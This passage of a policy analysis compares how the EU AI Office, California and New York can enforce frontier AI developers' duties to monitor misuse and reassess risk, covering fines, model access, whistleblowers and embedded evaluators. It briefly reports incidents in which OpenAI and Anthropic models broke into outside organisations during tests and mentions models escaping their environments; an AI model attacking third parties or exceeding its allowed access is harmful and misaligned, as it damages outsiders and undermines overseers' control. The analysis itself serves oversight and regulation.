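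The incentive not to look too closely is weaker in the EU, because the Code requires monitoring and *Article 101* of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently". A provider that missed obvious evidence of misuse therefore cannot defend itself just by proving that it did not know. But even a signatory still has some reason not to look, because poor monitoring is hard for outsiders to detect and a full assessment takes weeks of work.

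### What the AI Office can do

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can penalise the developer | The Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; the state's AI office for missing or false disclosure statements |
| Express power to test the model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

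The AI Office normally starts by talking to the provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the Office can use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require the provider to reduce risks, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

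Access is the most useful of these powers in a dispute about a trigger, because it lets the AI Office check the developer's claims with its own tests. If a signatory claims that its safeguards still stop 99% of dangerous requests, the Office can appoint independent experts to try to get past them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows the Commission to request the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests.

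The Commission would find it harder to justify fining a signatory for ignoring a trigger than the Code's wording suggests, because it fines providers for breaching the AI Act, not the Code. It would have to show that the signatory had grounds to reassess, that not reassessing breached the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and that the failure was at least negligent. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

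A misleading answer is easier to punish, because supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request is a separate ground for a fine. A company takes a large risk if it tells the AI Office in writing that it had no evidence of serious misuse when its own records contain some.

The possible fines are much larger in the EU than in the United States. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or 3% of its revenue, whereas California's maximum for one violation would be about 0.005%. Even for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large frontier developer, California's maximum is 0.2%.

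Fines take time, so the regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and they require only a prima facie finding of an infringement (one based on first appearances). The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the systemic risks from the model change significantly, so a signatory that persuaded the Office it had no need to reassess could face the same question again.

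The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers often. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

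Outsiders can make up for some of this. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, and its tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. Those companies may notice a change in a model's behaviour before its developer does.

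### The first requests and the reported investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

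Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", as quoted in The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The questions about monitoring matter most for misuse, because a provider's answers can later count against it. If a company tells the AI Office that staff review every flagged account within a week, it will struggle to claim that it did not know about an account its system flagged two months earlier.

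OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests about the summer's break-ins, in which their models attacked outside organisations during tests. Both had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

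People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission adopts this view, it will be questioning the quality of the two companies' assessments as well as whether they should have reported the break-ins. The main obstacle to this view is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release.

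The exemption would matter less if the Commission asked whether the companies had reassessed similar models they were already selling. The Commission would still have to show that the models are similar, but it can demand the evidence.

### The Attorney General and employees in California

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and the public. It must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. SB 53 does not let the office fine anyone or order a company to test a model. Only the Attorney General can sue. The statute creates no special power of inspection, so an investigation would depend on the ordinary power to subpoena documents and witnesses.

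The Attorney General first needs a reason to suspect a violation, and an employee is often the most likely source. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

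The second ground is more useful for enforcing a promise to reassess. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a new cyber assessment within 30 days of a major attack, and managers decide not to run it. A safety researcher can report the broken promise without showing that anyone is in danger. But if the developer only promised to reassess "where appropriate", the researcher has no clear violation to report and would have to base the report on the danger itself. A salesperson or support worker who learned of the decision would probably fall outside SB 53's protection, although California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of state law.

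Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and quarterly updates to its officers and directors. A warning that reaches the board leaves a dated record, which makes it harder for the company to deny having "discovered" an incident.

The penalties are a weaker deterrent, because a developer that expects a reassessment to delay a profitable product by a month may find it cheaper to risk a $1 million penalty. It would also have to consider bad publicity and that a court might count several violations, since SB 53 does not define how to count a continuing one.

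### New York's office and its power to make rules

DIGIT is the New York office that receives documents under the RAISE Act. Like its Californian counterpart, it must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can impose penalties itself only for problems with the disclosure statements that large developers file. The penalty is $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

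For the rest, the office depends on the Attorney General. EconoTimes reported that the Attorney General has created an AI unit to enforce the act. The New York State Senate bill instructs the office to consider passing on incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the Attorney General can then decide whether to sue.

The RAISE Act contains no protection for whistleblowers, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection is broader than SB 53's in that it isn't limited to safety staff.

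DIGIT could fill some of the act's gaps by using its power to add reporting rules. The subjects listed in the statute include information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols, and how developers send their frameworks to the office. The office could require a large developer to state, within 60 days of an incident, whether it had reassessed the model and, if not, why not. This would fit the office's power over disclosure because it would not order a new assessment. It would still force the company to make a decision and leave a record that investigators could compare with later evidence.

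Such a rule would reach most misuse only if it also covered events below the threshold for a critical safety incident. The office could include these events because the statute's list of examples is not exhaustive, but it would need to explain how including them promoted safety and transparency, the statute's stated purposes for additional reporting rules.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

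Evaluators who work inside a company can see evidence that regulators would otherwise have to request. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

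These evaluators could inform developers as well as the public. If METR tells Anthropic in writing that attackers can get past a safeguard, Anthropic knows about the problem whether or not it wanted to investigate. Under the Code, that warning may give it reasonable grounds to reassess. If the warning includes evidence that a critical safety incident has occurred, it could also start New York's 72-hour reporting period. A developer with good evaluators therefore has less to gain from poor monitoring.

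This works only for problems that the evaluators can see. An evaluator with access to a company's research systems may know a lot about how its models behave internally but little about how customers use them. Privacy rules may also keep customer conversations out of reach. For these arrangements to help detect misuse, the companies would need to let evaluators review their abuse investigations, or at least the resulting figures.

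The evaluators also depend on the company for access, and their findings may reach the public late or incomplete. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR on AI-accelerated research. It is also unclear whether the protection SB 53 gives employees covers the evaluators, because the company does not employ them.

When the AI Office chooses independent experts, it must consider any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This does not automatically exclude an organisation that has already worked for the provider, such as METR, but the provider could object to its appointment. The Office can still demand that the provider hand over any report the organisation wrote for it.

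### Proposals to change the rules

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law, but on 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the act, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The company would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

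The word "could" would set a much lower threshold than the present statute, because nobody would have to die or lose $1 billion in property. The definition would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring requirement is equally important, because a developer could no longer avoid a duty by not monitoring. But as described, the amendment concerns what models do before release. It would not cover a criminal who uses a released model to attack a hospital, and it does not call for reassessment after an incident.

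California's own proposals go further. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and expand incident reporting. Companies would need independent safety testing and verification at every stage, including deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

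Independent testing during deployment would come closest to a duty to reassess released models, and the developer would no longer be the only one deciding whether an old assessment still held. The recommendations announced so far do not specify how often testers would return or which events would prompt a new test, and most of the recommendations would need legislation. Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for independent testing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

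In the Carnegie Endowment's more cautious November report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors focus on how to put SB 53 into practice, including how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also think California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build its capacity for evaluation. Better information would help officials challenge a developer, but it would not create a new duty to redo a risk assessment.

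Since working on the report, one author has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one adviser to OpenAI. Regulators and developers compete to hire the few people with the expertise to judge these assessments.

### The case against tighter rules

Critics of tighter rules reasonably argue that after an attack, a warning can look obvious even if it was one of thousands in a monitoring system. If regulators punish developers for missing such warnings, companies may reassess constantly to protect themselves, and spend money on paperwork that could have gone to better safeguards. A rule that applies to all AI companies would also cost a small developer proportionally more than OpenAI or Google, and could protect the largest firms from competition.

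The regulator could also be wrong. Developers usually know their models best, and an agency with a few dozen specialists might misread a test or act under political pressure. A mistaken order to shut down a model could disrupt hospitals and other businesses that depend on it, harming people who had no part in the dispute.

These objections are stronger against emergency shutdowns and detailed state standards than against a duty to monitor released models and record why a company decided not to reassess one. A shutdown power should at least require evidence of serious danger, have a short time limit and be subject to quick review by a court. A careful developer already does most of the monitoring and recording, and the duty leaves the first judgement with the company. The duty could also protect a developer from being judged in hindsight, because a dated explanation would show what its staff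 knew at the time and why their decision was reasonable.
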